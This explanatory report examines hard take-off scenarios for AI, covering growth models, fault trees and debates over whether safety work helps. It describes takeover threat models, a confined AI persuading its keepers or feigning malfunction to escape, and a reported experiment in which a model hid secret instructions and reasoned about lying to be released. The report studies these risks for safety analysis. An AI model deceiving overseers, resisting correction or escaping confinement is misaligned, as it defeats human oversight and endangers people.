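# Hard take-off scenarios for artificial intelligence and the charge that they encourage fatalism or magical thinking

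## What a hard take-off is, and the two complaints against it

A take-off is the passage from artificial intelligence (AI) that roughly matches human ability to AI far beyond it. In a hard take-off, also called a fast take-off or "foom", that passage lasts minutes, hours or days, too short for people to respond. A soft or slow take-off stretches over years or longer, with useful intermediate systems along the way. Both are hypothetical, and the line between them is loose. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, allowed a soft take-off to be as short as "many months". Sarma thinks the difference matters because a soft take-off may give people a chance to step in if the first systems have serious design flaws.

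Engineers usually make things safe by watching them fail, finding the cause and correcting it. A hard take-off would leave no time for this, so people who expect one have reason to doubt that ordinary precautions will help much. Critics complain that this expectation encourages fatalism, the belief that nothing anyone does will change the outcome, or magical thinking, by which they mean crediting a machine or a remedy with decisive effects without explaining how they come about.

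### From Good's argument to Bostrom's time scales

The idea goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than people can, its successor could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He thought humanity's survival depended on building such a machine early, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, so he did not mean the idea mainly as a warning.

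Later writers call Good's loop recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly do the work that makes the next AI systems more capable. An intelligence explosion is the special case in which each round comes faster than the last. Suppose the first round takes a year and each later round brings the same gain in half the time of the one before. The rounds take 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … years, which never adds up to more than two years. If the first round takes a week, they all fit into two weeks. But if every round takes as long as the last, progress is steady, and if the easy improvements run out, the loop becomes very slow. Good's argument supports the existence of a loop but does not establish its pace.

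The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified take-offs by their duration in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), whose title refers to an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all intellectual work. He measured the time from a roughly human-level system to one that far exceeds all of present-day humanity combined. A slow take-off takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. In his simple equation for the rate of growth, the rate rises with the effort that goes into improving a system and falls with the system's resistance to improvement. He expected a slow take-off to give governments time to react and developers time to test stronger systems step by step, according to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a catalogue of the competing terms.

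Some critics of measuring a take-off by elapsed time would rather measure how much alignment work people could get done during it. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. This is harder to measure than time but closer to what people care about. Tobias Baumann, a researcher on long-term risks, objects to using "human-level" AI as the starting point. He argues that AI will probably surpass people in some fields while it lags in others, so there may be no moment at which it becomes human-level. He would track the share of world economic activity that autonomous AI systems carry out.

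Sarma also cautioned that the word "explosion" suggests sudden destruction. Take-off speed describes how fast machines gain intelligence, and the world need not visibly change at the same speed. He argued that a hard take-off would disrupt the world less than a soft one, because a far more capable system would act with more insight and precision. But he assumed that its designers had already given it the right goals, and people who fear a hard take-off doubt that anyone will manage this on the first attempt.

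### Speed, discontinuity and concentration

Arguments about take-off often conflate how long the transition takes, whether it breaks with the earlier trend, and whether it happens inside one project. In *Takeoff speeds*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) described the old dispute in these combined terms, as one between a breakthrough within a small group and a continuous acceleration. These properties can occur separately, and which of them hold affects what people could do.

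A discontinuity is a jump well above the earlier trend. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, measures its size as the number of years the old rate of progress would have needed to produce the same gain. If a test score had been rising by two points a year and a single new system added twenty, the discontinuity would be ten years.

World economic output over the last 10,000 years shows how progress can be fast without being discontinuous. It roughly follows a hyperbola, a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the one before. The industrial revolution looks sudden on a scale of millennia, but it lies on the same curve as the slow centuries before it, so *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* calls this "continuous, but fast". Whether progress counts as continuous does depend on which trend one extends. A forecaster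 in 1800 who projected the growth of the previous century would have badly underestimated growth in the next.

Powered flight and nuclear weapons did arrive discontinuously. Very few people were working on flight, so the Wright brothers could get far ahead of everyone else by making several breakthroughs in quick succession. With nuclear weapons the reason was physical. A chain reaction does not start until all the pieces are in place, so a bomb project that lacks one of them has little of use. The explanation for flight hardly fits AI, which attracts enormous effort. A case for discontinuity in AI therefore needs a threshold like the one for a chain reaction, below which a system's attempts to design a successor fizzle out and above which they keep going.

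In their 2008 debate, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), disagreed mainly about concentration. Yudkowsky pictured a single system that soon outstrips the whole world's ability to control it. Hanson thought that no project would get so far ahead of the others, but he did not expect change to be slow. He argued that machine intelligence, which he expected to come from software copies of human brains, could double the world economy in months. Eric Drexler, an engineer who expects AI to take the form of many specialised services, goes further and treats self-improvement as a matter of degree. At one extreme the entire world works to improve a system, much as existing technology already helps to improve technology, and at the other a lone system improves only itself, with almost no outside help.

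### Christiano's economic definition

Christiano proposed a definition of slow take-off that people could check against economic statistics. A take-off is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a one-year interval. An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year doubling, and so on. A take-off that fails this test is fast. A third possibility is that world output never doubles within a year.

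"Slow" is a relative word here. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year, whereas output growing at 3 per cent a year takes more than 23 years to double. Christiano means a smooth take-off, which may even arrive sooner because weaker AI systems would already be speeding up research along the way. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* criticises the term for this reason.

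In an analysis for AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo checked whether the world economy has ever failed Christiano's test. He searched estimates of world output reaching back well before 10,000 BC for any doubling that was not preceded by another taking at most four times as long, and found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the thousand years up to 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as little as four thousand. It also seems to have doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, without having doubled in the 24,000 years before, though records from that period are sparse. The industrial revolution does not qualify. A fast take-off would be unlike anything in the last five thousand years, but this counts only moderately against it, because history offers very few great accelerations to learn from and one of them seems to have been fast by this measure. Christiano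 gives a fast take-off about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Yudkowsky rejects this measure because he expects growth to stay near 5 per cent a year until a machine kills everyone within seconds. Bostrom and Christiano also measure different periods, since Bostrom starts when AI reaches human level and Christiano's test mostly concerns the years before. A take-off could therefore be slow by Christiano's definition and still end with a leap that takes days, after several years in which weaker systems had upended the economy and given people warnings and practice. This report uses "hard take-off" in Bostrom's sense of a very short transition, which leaves open how much happens beforehand.

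What people should work on now also depends on what happens before the most powerful systems arrive. If the danger will never be more obvious than it is today, people should start on the difficult technical problems of alignment immediately, but if the world will change a great deal first, it makes more sense to build up governance and institutions. *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, an introduction to a long exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano, gives this as a main reason the disagreement matters.

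### The complaints and the alternative

The French AI safety centre CeSIA says in its textbook that many current safety methods consist of testing systems, finding problems and making improvements. In a fast take-off, it warns, developers might get only one chance. People can easily conclude from this that nothing will help.

The economics blogger Noah Smith came close to taking that step in the autumn of 2026. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* he wrote that if an intelligence explosion is possible, "it's going to happen", and that people can probably do little about how it turns out. Halving the pace of AI progress might delay it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He did not believe that anyone could arrange a complete halt, and he expected alignment research to fall behind as soon as the explosion began. He joked that the extra years would be good for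 seeing loved ones and trying new restaurants. Smith's resignation is conditional, because he does not claim that an explosion is coming. It also depends on two assumptions besides speed. The first is that a possible explosion is certain to happen, for which he relies on the novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that competition would drive someone to build such machines whatever the law said. The second is that alignment work done before the explosion could not make it safe.

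Critics think this attitude comes from how people talk about AI. In ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype*, a columnist recalls the Y2K scare over computers that could not handle the date change in 2000. The fault needed extensive repair, testing and coordination, but it had identifiable causes and practical solutions, and predictions of apocalypse arguably made it seem beyond human control. In Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, another critic objects to a story that makes technical advance "tantamount to an inevitable law of nature". Both critics are attacking the AI industry's talk of inevitability as much as any argument for a hard take-off, and a person can accept either idea without the other. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that coming models could improve themselves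 beyond human capabilities, and in the same post urged the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable.

Critics see magical thinking in ideas about both the machines and the remedies. The psychologist Steven Pinker complains that doom scenarios treat superintelligence as "perfect omniscience". He says any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. The blogger Scott Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that he doesn't need to assume omniscience. He argues that each generation of models has been more intelligent than the one before, and that if this continues, some generation will pass human beings. This is a fair reply to the charge of omniscience, but it does not by itself show that a machine could pass us in days, since experiments take time.

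*The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, responds to a call for an international treaty to ban superintelligence and dismisses the solutions that "doomers" propose as often "unrealistic and ineffectual". People can also put their faith in the machine itself as the one decisive remedy. Good thought that human survival depended on an ultraintelligent machine, and in his abstract he called it a "deus ex machina", the god whom ancient playwrights lowered onto the stage to settle the plot.

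The critics propose incremental safety instead, which means lowering risk through many partial measures that people test and correct as systems grow more capable. The columnist in ITWeb would start with who approves an AI system for use, who checks its outputs and who answers for its failures. The critic in Persuasion wants independent experts to monitor, test and approve the more powerful systems, under clear government standards like those for railways, aviation and nuclear energy. But those industries learned much of what they know from accidents that society survived. Incremental safety needs failures that society can survive and enough time to learn from them, and a hard take-off might allow neither. Defenders of incremental safety have to argue that a hard take-off is unlikely, or that partial measures would still help if one came.

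That leaves four questions for the evidence.

1. Is a hard take-off likely? Good's loop might speed up, hold steady or run down, and growth models and measurements of AI progress bear on which.
2. Would a hard take-off defeat mitigation? Even if the leap itself took only days, work that people had finished beforehand might still affect how it went.
3. Does believing in a hard take-off produce resignation or magical thinking? The answer lies in what believers do and how audiences react, and it cannot show whether the belief is true. A forecast can be both discouraging and correct.
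4. Do gradual measures work? If they fail on the systems that exist today, the critics may be right about fatalism and still have nothing better to offer.

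## Why a hard take-off seems to leave no room for mitigation

The case for thinking that a hard take-off would defeat mitigation has four premises.

1. People would have no time to notice a fault and correct it.
2. Earlier systems would be too weak to reveal the danger. The faults that matter in a superintelligence would not show up in systems that people can study safely.
3. People would get no second try. A failure would kill them or take control away from them for good.
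4. One system could overpower everyone else, including any other AI systems that might have restrained it.

If all four are true, the outcome depends on what people settled before the take-off began. That is alarming, but the situation is hopeless only if people cannot prepare well enough, or if anything short of complete preparation is worthless.

### How well the premises hold up

MIRI's 2025 essay *The Problem* defends versions of all four. It pictures a superintelligence as a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, completing about two hundred years of research every week. The essay admits that physical experiments would slow this nation down, much as a car that is a hundred times faster would not make grocery shopping a hundred times faster. But it expects a mind that thinks so quickly to plan its work so that it needs few experiments.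 People would then have little time to correct a system with the wrong goal, and the essay expects the system to resist correction because a new goal would interfere with the old one.

MIRI distrusts evidence from weaker systems because a system that cannot take over is in a different position from one that can. Its essay compares relying on such evidence to giving someone power in a board game, in front of an audience, to find out whether they would abuse real power. A system with an unwanted goal could behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending, so its developers would learn little from its good behaviour in tests.

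Weaker systems have shown some deceptive behavior, though. MIRI itself cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a model to follow secret instructions. The model hid them during testing and reasoned, clumsily, about when to lie so that its developers would release it.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, finds such early evidence encouraging. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2025, he recalled older charts that showed AI shooting past the range between a slow-witted person and Einstein, and he thinks events have proved them wrong. By his count, researchers had already had two and a half years with systems capable enough to show early versions of the worrying problems but too weak to take over. A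 hard take-off could still follow, but people would already have had relevant systems to learn from, which the pessimistic argument assumes they would not. Tests on weaker systems still cannot establish whether a remedy that works on them will work on a much stronger one.

Christiano thinks Yudkowsky confuses the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can learn nothing about it beforehand from experiments and failures. A commenter on *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* quotes his complaint that Yudkowsky moves back and forth between the two. Christiano expects people to learn a great deal beforehand.

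Someone can accept this and still expect a disaster. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* imagines an inventor who can build steam-powered water pumps and now has to build a steam-powered vehicle. She has never heard of brakes, and if she makes a mistake she dies. Her experience with pumps is useful, but nothing about a pump shows why a vehicle needs brakes. The analogy works to the extent that the last step introduces a new kind of problem. A larger gap between the last safe system and the first dangerous one makes such surprises more likely, and this is probably the main way a hard take-off makes alignment harder.

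*On first critical tries in AI alignment* ties the "first critical try" to the first moment, if there ever is one, when AIs hold a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning roughly that they could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. People will have tried to align many systems before then. A hard take-off inside one project would probably produce the unilateral version, in which a single AI could do this without help from other AIs.

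Speed alone does not make a failure final. If a system became superhuman in two days but could not overpower everyone, its failure might do terrible damage, but people would still be there to respond. They lose their second try only because nobody can undo what the system has done, so the argument depends largely on the claim that one system could overpower everyone. Such a system could also emerge from a take-off lasting five years. Speed adds to the danger because it gives rivals less time to catch up and researchers less time with systems of intermediate strength.

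### What Barrett and Baum's fault tree leaves open

Engineers use fault trees to study the safety of nuclear power plants. They start from an accident and work backwards through the events that could combine to cause it. An AND gate means that an outcome occurs only if all of the events below it occur, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree for a catastrophe that starts with a "seed" AI, a system able to begin improving itself.

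In Barrett and Baum's tree, the catastrophe needs six conditions. Superintelligence has to be achievable through self-improvement, someone has to build the seed AI, and containment has to fail. People also have to fail to give the system safe goals, the system must not arrive at safe goals by itself, and nothing must deter it from acting. Blocking any one condition would prevent the catastrophe. They gave no probabilities, so the tree shows where people could act but not how likely they are to succeed.

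A hard take-off, which in their words leaves "no opportunity for human intervention", removes some of the measures in their model but not others.

| Measure | Hard take-off | Soft take-off |
|---|---|---|
| Review boards that stop or redirect risky projects | Available before launch | Available |
| Safe and stable goals in the seed AI, perhaps with a mathematical proof | Available before launch | Available |
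| Steering the AI's goals with reward and punishment as it improves | Not available | Available |
| Enhancing human abilities so that people can keep up | Too slow | May work for much of the take-off |
| Confinement, which limits how the AI can affect the world | Available if ready beforehand | Available |
| Other AIs that stop any one AI from gaining control | Available if ready beforehand | Available |

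The measures that could still work in a hard take-off all have weaknesses. A review board in one country has no power over projects in another without a treaty, and it may never hear of a secret project. A confined AI might persuade its keepers to let it out, or pretend to malfunction so that they switch off the confinement for a while. AIs that police other AIs need both the ability and the motive. The first system to gain an advantage may keep it, in which case its designers would need to have built it for policing from the start. A mathematical proof could give developers high confidence in a system's goals but no guarantee, and waiting for one might delay the launch.

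People may also be able to influence the speed of the take-off. Barrett and Baum report a suggestion from earlier writers that a seed AI built sooner would improve more slowly, because its hardware and programming tools would be less advanced. But its designers would also have had less time to make it safe. The model also allows for direct limits on self-improvement, which would keep a seed AI from starting to improve itself or stop its successors from continuing.

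Barrett and Baum thought it was unclear whether making an AI's goals safe requires both the measures developers build in before launch and those they take during the take-off, or whether either set is enough. If either is enough, developers could succeed even in a hard take-off by doing all the work in advance. If they need both, a hard take-off rules out safe goals by human design, and people would have to rely on containment or on one of the other conditions for catastrophe failing to occur. Anyone who thinks that advance work on an AI's goals must fail in a hard take-off is assuming that developers need both.

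Preparation may still be useful even if nobody can make corrections after a hard take-off begins. Suppose the chance of a good outcome depends on both the work people finish beforehand and the corrections they make once the take-off has begun. A hard take-off eliminates the corrections. Fatalism also requires that the earlier work make no difference, and no fact about the take-off's speed can establish that.

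Space engineers are in a similar position because they can rarely repair a probe after launch. As MIRI notes in making a different point, they plan carefully and run cheap simulations because real tests are slow and expensive. The difficulty of making repairs gives them more reason to prepare. MIRI applies the same logic to policy. Its research leaders put the chance of human extinction at over 90 per cent if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. They want governments to start now on an "off switch", the arrangements needed to shut down or ban the most advanced AI projects.

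### The threshold success curve

One can still argue that most preparation is useless by assuming that safety work adds almost nothing to the chance of survival until people have done a critical amount of it. This assumption is known as the threshold success curve, which Yudkowsky called the logistic success curve after the S-shaped function that describes it.

*Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a fictional dialogue published by MIRI in 2017, argues that effort multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. Amber has invested in a company whose drones will buy and sell goods, and she worries that its leader takes security too lightly. She tells Coral, a security expert, that raising the chance of a secure product from 0 to 10 per cent would be valuable. Coral replies that if the odds against success are 1,000,000 to 1, good advice might improve them fivefold,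 to 200,000 to 1. To one decimal place, the chance of success would still be 0.0 per cent.

The same fivefold improvement would raise a project's chance of success from 15 per cent to about 47 per cent. Coral says a project starting at 15 per cent would be well worth improving. Her advice is therefore about where to put one's effort. She tells Amber to give up on this company and says a rival project under better leadership might be worth trying, although she doubts Amber could find the right person to run it.

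A small model shows what the curve implies for AI safety. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from any data. Let x be the number of units of safety work that people have done, and let the chance of success be

1 / (1 + exp(−(x − 10))).

The threshold here is 10 units, where the chance of success is 50 per cent. Going from 2 units to 3 raises the chance from 0.03 to 0.09 per cent, while going from 9 to 10 raises it from 27 to 50 per cent. Someone who knows the threshold is 10 and expects the total to stop at 3 can reasonably think the third unit was hardly worth the effort.

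But nobody knows where the threshold for aligning a superintelligence lies. Suppose that it is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 20 units. The chance of success is then the average of the curve over all those possible thresholds, which works out as

[ln(1 + exp(x)) − ln(1 + exp(x − 20))] / 20.

| Step | Threshold known to be 10 | Threshold anywhere from 0 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 3 units | 0.03% to 0.09% | 10.6% to 15.2% |
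| From 9 to 10 units | 27% to 50% | 45% to 50% |

The step from 2 to 3 units now adds about 4.6 percentage points, roughly eighty times as much as before. That is nearly as much as the step from 9 to 10 adds, because the threshold could be just ahead. Although the curve for any particular threshold is as steep as ever, uncertainty about where the threshold lies is enough to restore the value of early work.

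This result depends on assigning substantial probability to low thresholds. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 10 to 30 units, the step from 2 to 3 is worth only about 0.003 of a percentage point. A pessimist who is confident that alignment is very difficult can therefore reject the calculation. But that confidence requires evidence about alignment itself, which the shape of the curve does not provide.

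Early work can still be useful when the threshold is known and distant, if other people will add to it. Take the threshold of 10 again, and suppose everyone else's work will eventually bring the total to 9. One more unit then raises the chance of success from 27 to 50 per cent, whether someone does it today or at the last moment. In a hard take-off the work has to be finished before the leap begins, which is a reason to do it early.

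Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he had never seen why he should give any argument for treating a partial victory as worthless even a 50 per cent chance of being right, which is a weaker claim than that all such arguments are wrong. As he understands it, that view assumes that an advanced AI will ruthlessly maximise something. If this is exactly what people want, everything is fine, and if it is anything else, everybody dies. Karnofsky sees a large gap between an AI that does things its developers dislike and one that tries to take over the world. He points out that human beings have plenty of ugly drives and still do useful work together. If AI systems can also be somewhat misaligned without being murderous, partial progress on safety could still help.

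He admits that he has tried hard to understand the threshold view and failed, so his account of it may not be the one its supporters would give. He also has a financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, its president and co-founder, which makes it convenient for him to believe that partial measures by a single company are worth having. Neither fact refutes his objection, which depends on whether a slightly wrong goal in a superintelligence is slightly bad or fatal. Experience with weaker systems is only indirect evidence on that question.

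### When only some developers are careful

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky for 80,000 Hours, raised the worry that a partial victory could also be worthless if a single reckless project is enough to ruin everything. Karnofsky answered that the side with most of the resources usually wins. Most countries keep reasonable order even though criminals ignore rules that bind the police. If the companies with the best models take even modest precautions, their AIs could help detect and stop the dangerous ones.

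Wiblin replied that a very fast intelligence explosion makes the bad outcome much more plausible, because one group could gain a decisive lead before anyone else reacted. This is a good reply to the comparison with the police, since having 90 per cent of the world's resources when the take-off starts may give little advantage a week later.

Karnofsky's better answer is that the explosion could begin at one of the more careful companies. A reckless group that followed would be behind and short of resources. If, for example, four companies were equally likely to reach a take-off first and one of them took adequate precautions, there would be a 25 per cent chance that the decisive system came from a careful company. If three did, the chance would be 75 per cent. Spreading safety measures from one company to others would therefore help even if a single system overpowered all the rest. The benefit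 shrinks if recklessness makes a company faster, as Wiblin feared it might, and disappears if no precautions are adequate.

### The claim that safety measures make the failure worse

Some philosophers even argue that safety work could do harm. *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2024) describes a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks an onlooker for chalk to improve her grip. If she falls now, she will break a few bones. With the chalk she will climb higher before she falls, and the fall may kill her, so it would be wrong to give it to her.

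Their argument about AI has four premises, which they state in terms of expectations so that only the first requires certainty.

1. A safety failure is sure to occur. For AI, they count an event as a failure if it is directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the world can expect to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
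4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not make AI safer. The argument does not apply to sterilising surgical instruments or locking the front door, because these precautions do not make the instruments or burglars more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues present the conclusion as a puzzle, invite readers to decide which premise to reject, and consider three replies.

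Optimists reject the first premise. For them to be right, safety has to improve faster than the danger grows. Making accidents rarer is not enough, because the longer the wait for the next accident, the worse it will be. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve that fast, for three reasons. First, safety measures have to work through fallible people, rules and physical devices, a problem they call bottlenecking. Second, near-perfect safety requires very fine control while damage requires none, just as hitting the bullseye is much harder than hitting the dartboard. Third, even if AI helps people keep safety and danger in balance, the balance will fluctuate, and one bad spell may be enough to cause a disaster.

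Proponents of mitigation accept that a failure will happen and try to reduce its harm. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary mitigation, such as developing antivirals against a virus that an AI is about to spread, but they doubt that it could deal with a final catastrophe, for much the same reasons they give against optimism. They also warn that mitigation might delay failures or make their timing more variable. If damage grows steeply with an AI's power, more variable timing increases the average harm, because a much later failure adds more harm than a much earlier one avoids.

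They admit that some measures do not fit their argument. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab them to slow her fall, so her first fall might start from a greater height and still hurt her less. Whether a given AI safety measure is more like chalk or more like handles is a practical question about that measure that a general argument cannot answer.

The holist objects to judging everything by the first failure. One version of the objection says that the benefits of AI along the way could outweigh the eventual catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues consider this a dangerous gamble. Another version supposes that catastrophe is unavoidable. They illustrate this with a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If somebody can save only the village, doing so is still obviously right, even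 though the first successful attack will then be on the larger town. They reply that nobody can be sure AI will cause a catastrophe, and that safety measures might bring one forward by making AI look safe and attracting more investment.

According to the remaining version of holism, people learn from failures. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every later climb worse too. This answer seems hasty because it leaves out what happens between the climbs.

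Suppose, using invented numbers, that an early accident does 10 units of harm and a later catastrophe does 1,000. Without a particular safety measure, the accident is sure to happen and the catastrophe follows with probability q. With the measure, there is no accident and the catastrophe follows with probability p. The expected harm is 10 + 1,000q without the measure and 1,000p with it. If the catastrophe is certain in both cases, p and q are both 1, and the measure prevents 10 units of harm. The measure does more harm than good only if p exceeds q by more than one percentage point, which means the accident would have to make the catastrophe less likely.

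The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the first two premises, which are hard to combine. The second premise treats a small early failure as a way of avoiding a large later one. That might work if the early failure were a warning shot, a harmful AI failure small enough to survive that shows people a larger danger, because they might then correct the fault or stop development. But if people can learn enough from an accident to avert a catastrophe, the catastrophe was not inevitable, and the holist is right that people learn something from failures. If people learn too slowly, as Cappelen and colleagues argue against the holist, letting the accident happen achieves little.

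The third premise is the most useful one in practice. A safety measure can hide faults, or make a system acceptable for more powerful uses, without reducing the risk of the worst outcome. This is a reason to choose safety measures carefully, but it does not count against measures that do reduce that risk.

Cappelen and colleagues describe AI development as a continuing process with rising risks, which they contrast with Yudkowsky's idea of a sudden event. Their argument fits a hard take-off badly because it depends on an early accident small enough for people to recover or learn from. If weaker systems reveal almost nothing about the later danger, as the pessimistic case for a hard take-off assumes, people would learn very little from an early accident. The best remaining reason to let one happen would be the hope that it frightened people into stopping.

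## Whether AI self-improvement would keep accelerating: growth models and measurements

A hard take-off requires Good's loop to keep speeding up, so that the whole process takes only days. Economists have worked out conditions for such an acceleration, and AI companies have begun to publish figures that help test whether those conditions hold.

### From Bostrom's equation to the returns parameter

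Bostrom's equation for the speed of a take-off is

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the design effort, and recalcitrance is the resistance to improvement. Once a system does most of the design work itself, optimisation power grows along with its intelligence. If the two are proportional and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows by the same percentage every year. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows by the same amount every year. The percentage growth rate rises only if recalcitrance falls or optimisation power grows faster than intelligence.

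Nobody has units for recalcitrance, so economists use a version of the equation whose terms they can estimate. It comes from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones of how research produces ideas. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to AI. Their co-authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff of Anthropic and its rival OpenAI. They write

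dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and E is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at once. It is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as the software improves.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of automated researchers those computers can run, so E is proportional to A. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β, which means the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1.

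This ratio, the returns parameter r, is the number of times software capability doubles when cumulative research input doubles. At r = 1, doubling cumulative research doubles software capability and therefore the automated workforce, which is just enough to produce the next doubling in the same time. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each doubling takes less time than the last, and slows down if r is below 1, even though AI is doing all the work.

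Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. This rule assumes β is 1, close to the average of 1.01 that Chan and colleagues use.

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5.2 months | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 6.9 months | 20.9 months | 121 months |

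Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. Even in the accelerating case they take almost three years, so progress can accelerate without an overnight jump. If r stayed at 1.2, doublings would eventually take a day each, but only after about 38 of them, when the software would be some 200 billion times better than at the start.

Chan and colleagues' central figures give a faster result. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Extending their formula further shrinks the doubling time to a day after about 19 months.

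Their calculation uses an average λ of 1.40, so doubling the researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers get in each other's way. Lowering λ to 1 with r unchanged lengthens the 17 months to about 23. In both versions, the phase that lasts days comes after more than a year of progress, at the end of the run, where the formula is least reliable. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested such models on growth of a few per cent a year, and that the models, taken to the limit, give infinite progress in a finite time.

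These timings also assume that the first doubling after full automation takes as long as a doubling takes now, but it might be much shorter. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's. The leading companies now employ thousands. A sudden increase that large could speed up research immediately, whatever the value of r. The effect would be smaller and more spread out if AI took over research tasks gradually, or if the new researchers had to wait for computers for their experiments.

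### Estimates of r

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated that r was between 1 and 4 in a 2025 report for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Later that year, Davidson and Thomas Houlden chose a value of 1.2. Ege Erdil and colleagues had found a lower value for computer chess programs in 2024, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published higher ones in 2025 with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects these estimates and adds one from October 2026.

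| Estimate | Evidence | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Progress in several fields against growth in research input | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
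| Tadepalli | Computing needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance, and other efficiency estimates | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. The data are therefore some evidence of acceleration, but not conclusive.

The estimates of r may also be systematically too high or too low. Researchers based them on years in which computing power grew very quickly, so they may have credited better software with gains that came from bigger computers, which would make the estimates too high. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which helps a great deal in large training runs but little in small ones. Most of the estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and this omission would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill measured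 research effort by counting authors on published papers, which could bias the result either way.

Tadepalli objects that these models consider only the total amount of research effort, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible. His own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research a given computer can produce on those tasks. An explosion needs both to improve quickly, because the tasks that still need people limit progress if only efficiency improves, and the same computers have to spread their work over more and more tasks if only capability improves.

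Tadepalli estimates efficiency by dividing two growth rates. The computing needed for a fixed level of performance has been falling at 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, while research staff has grown at 0.86, which gives a ratio of 1.07. For capability, he uses the time horizon published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, that an AI model completes successfully half the time. He calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the research work that people still have to do, which puts the returns on capability at 3.45, well above 1.

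When he varied all the inputs over their plausible ranges, an explosion occurred in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulated cases. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only cover the published evidence. Almost half of the uncertainty comes from one number, the speed at which efficiency improves. No explosion occurred in the fifth of cases where efficiency improved most slowly, but one occurred in 85 per cent of cases in the fastest fifth. The companies that build the most advanced models could reduce this uncertainty by publishing better data.

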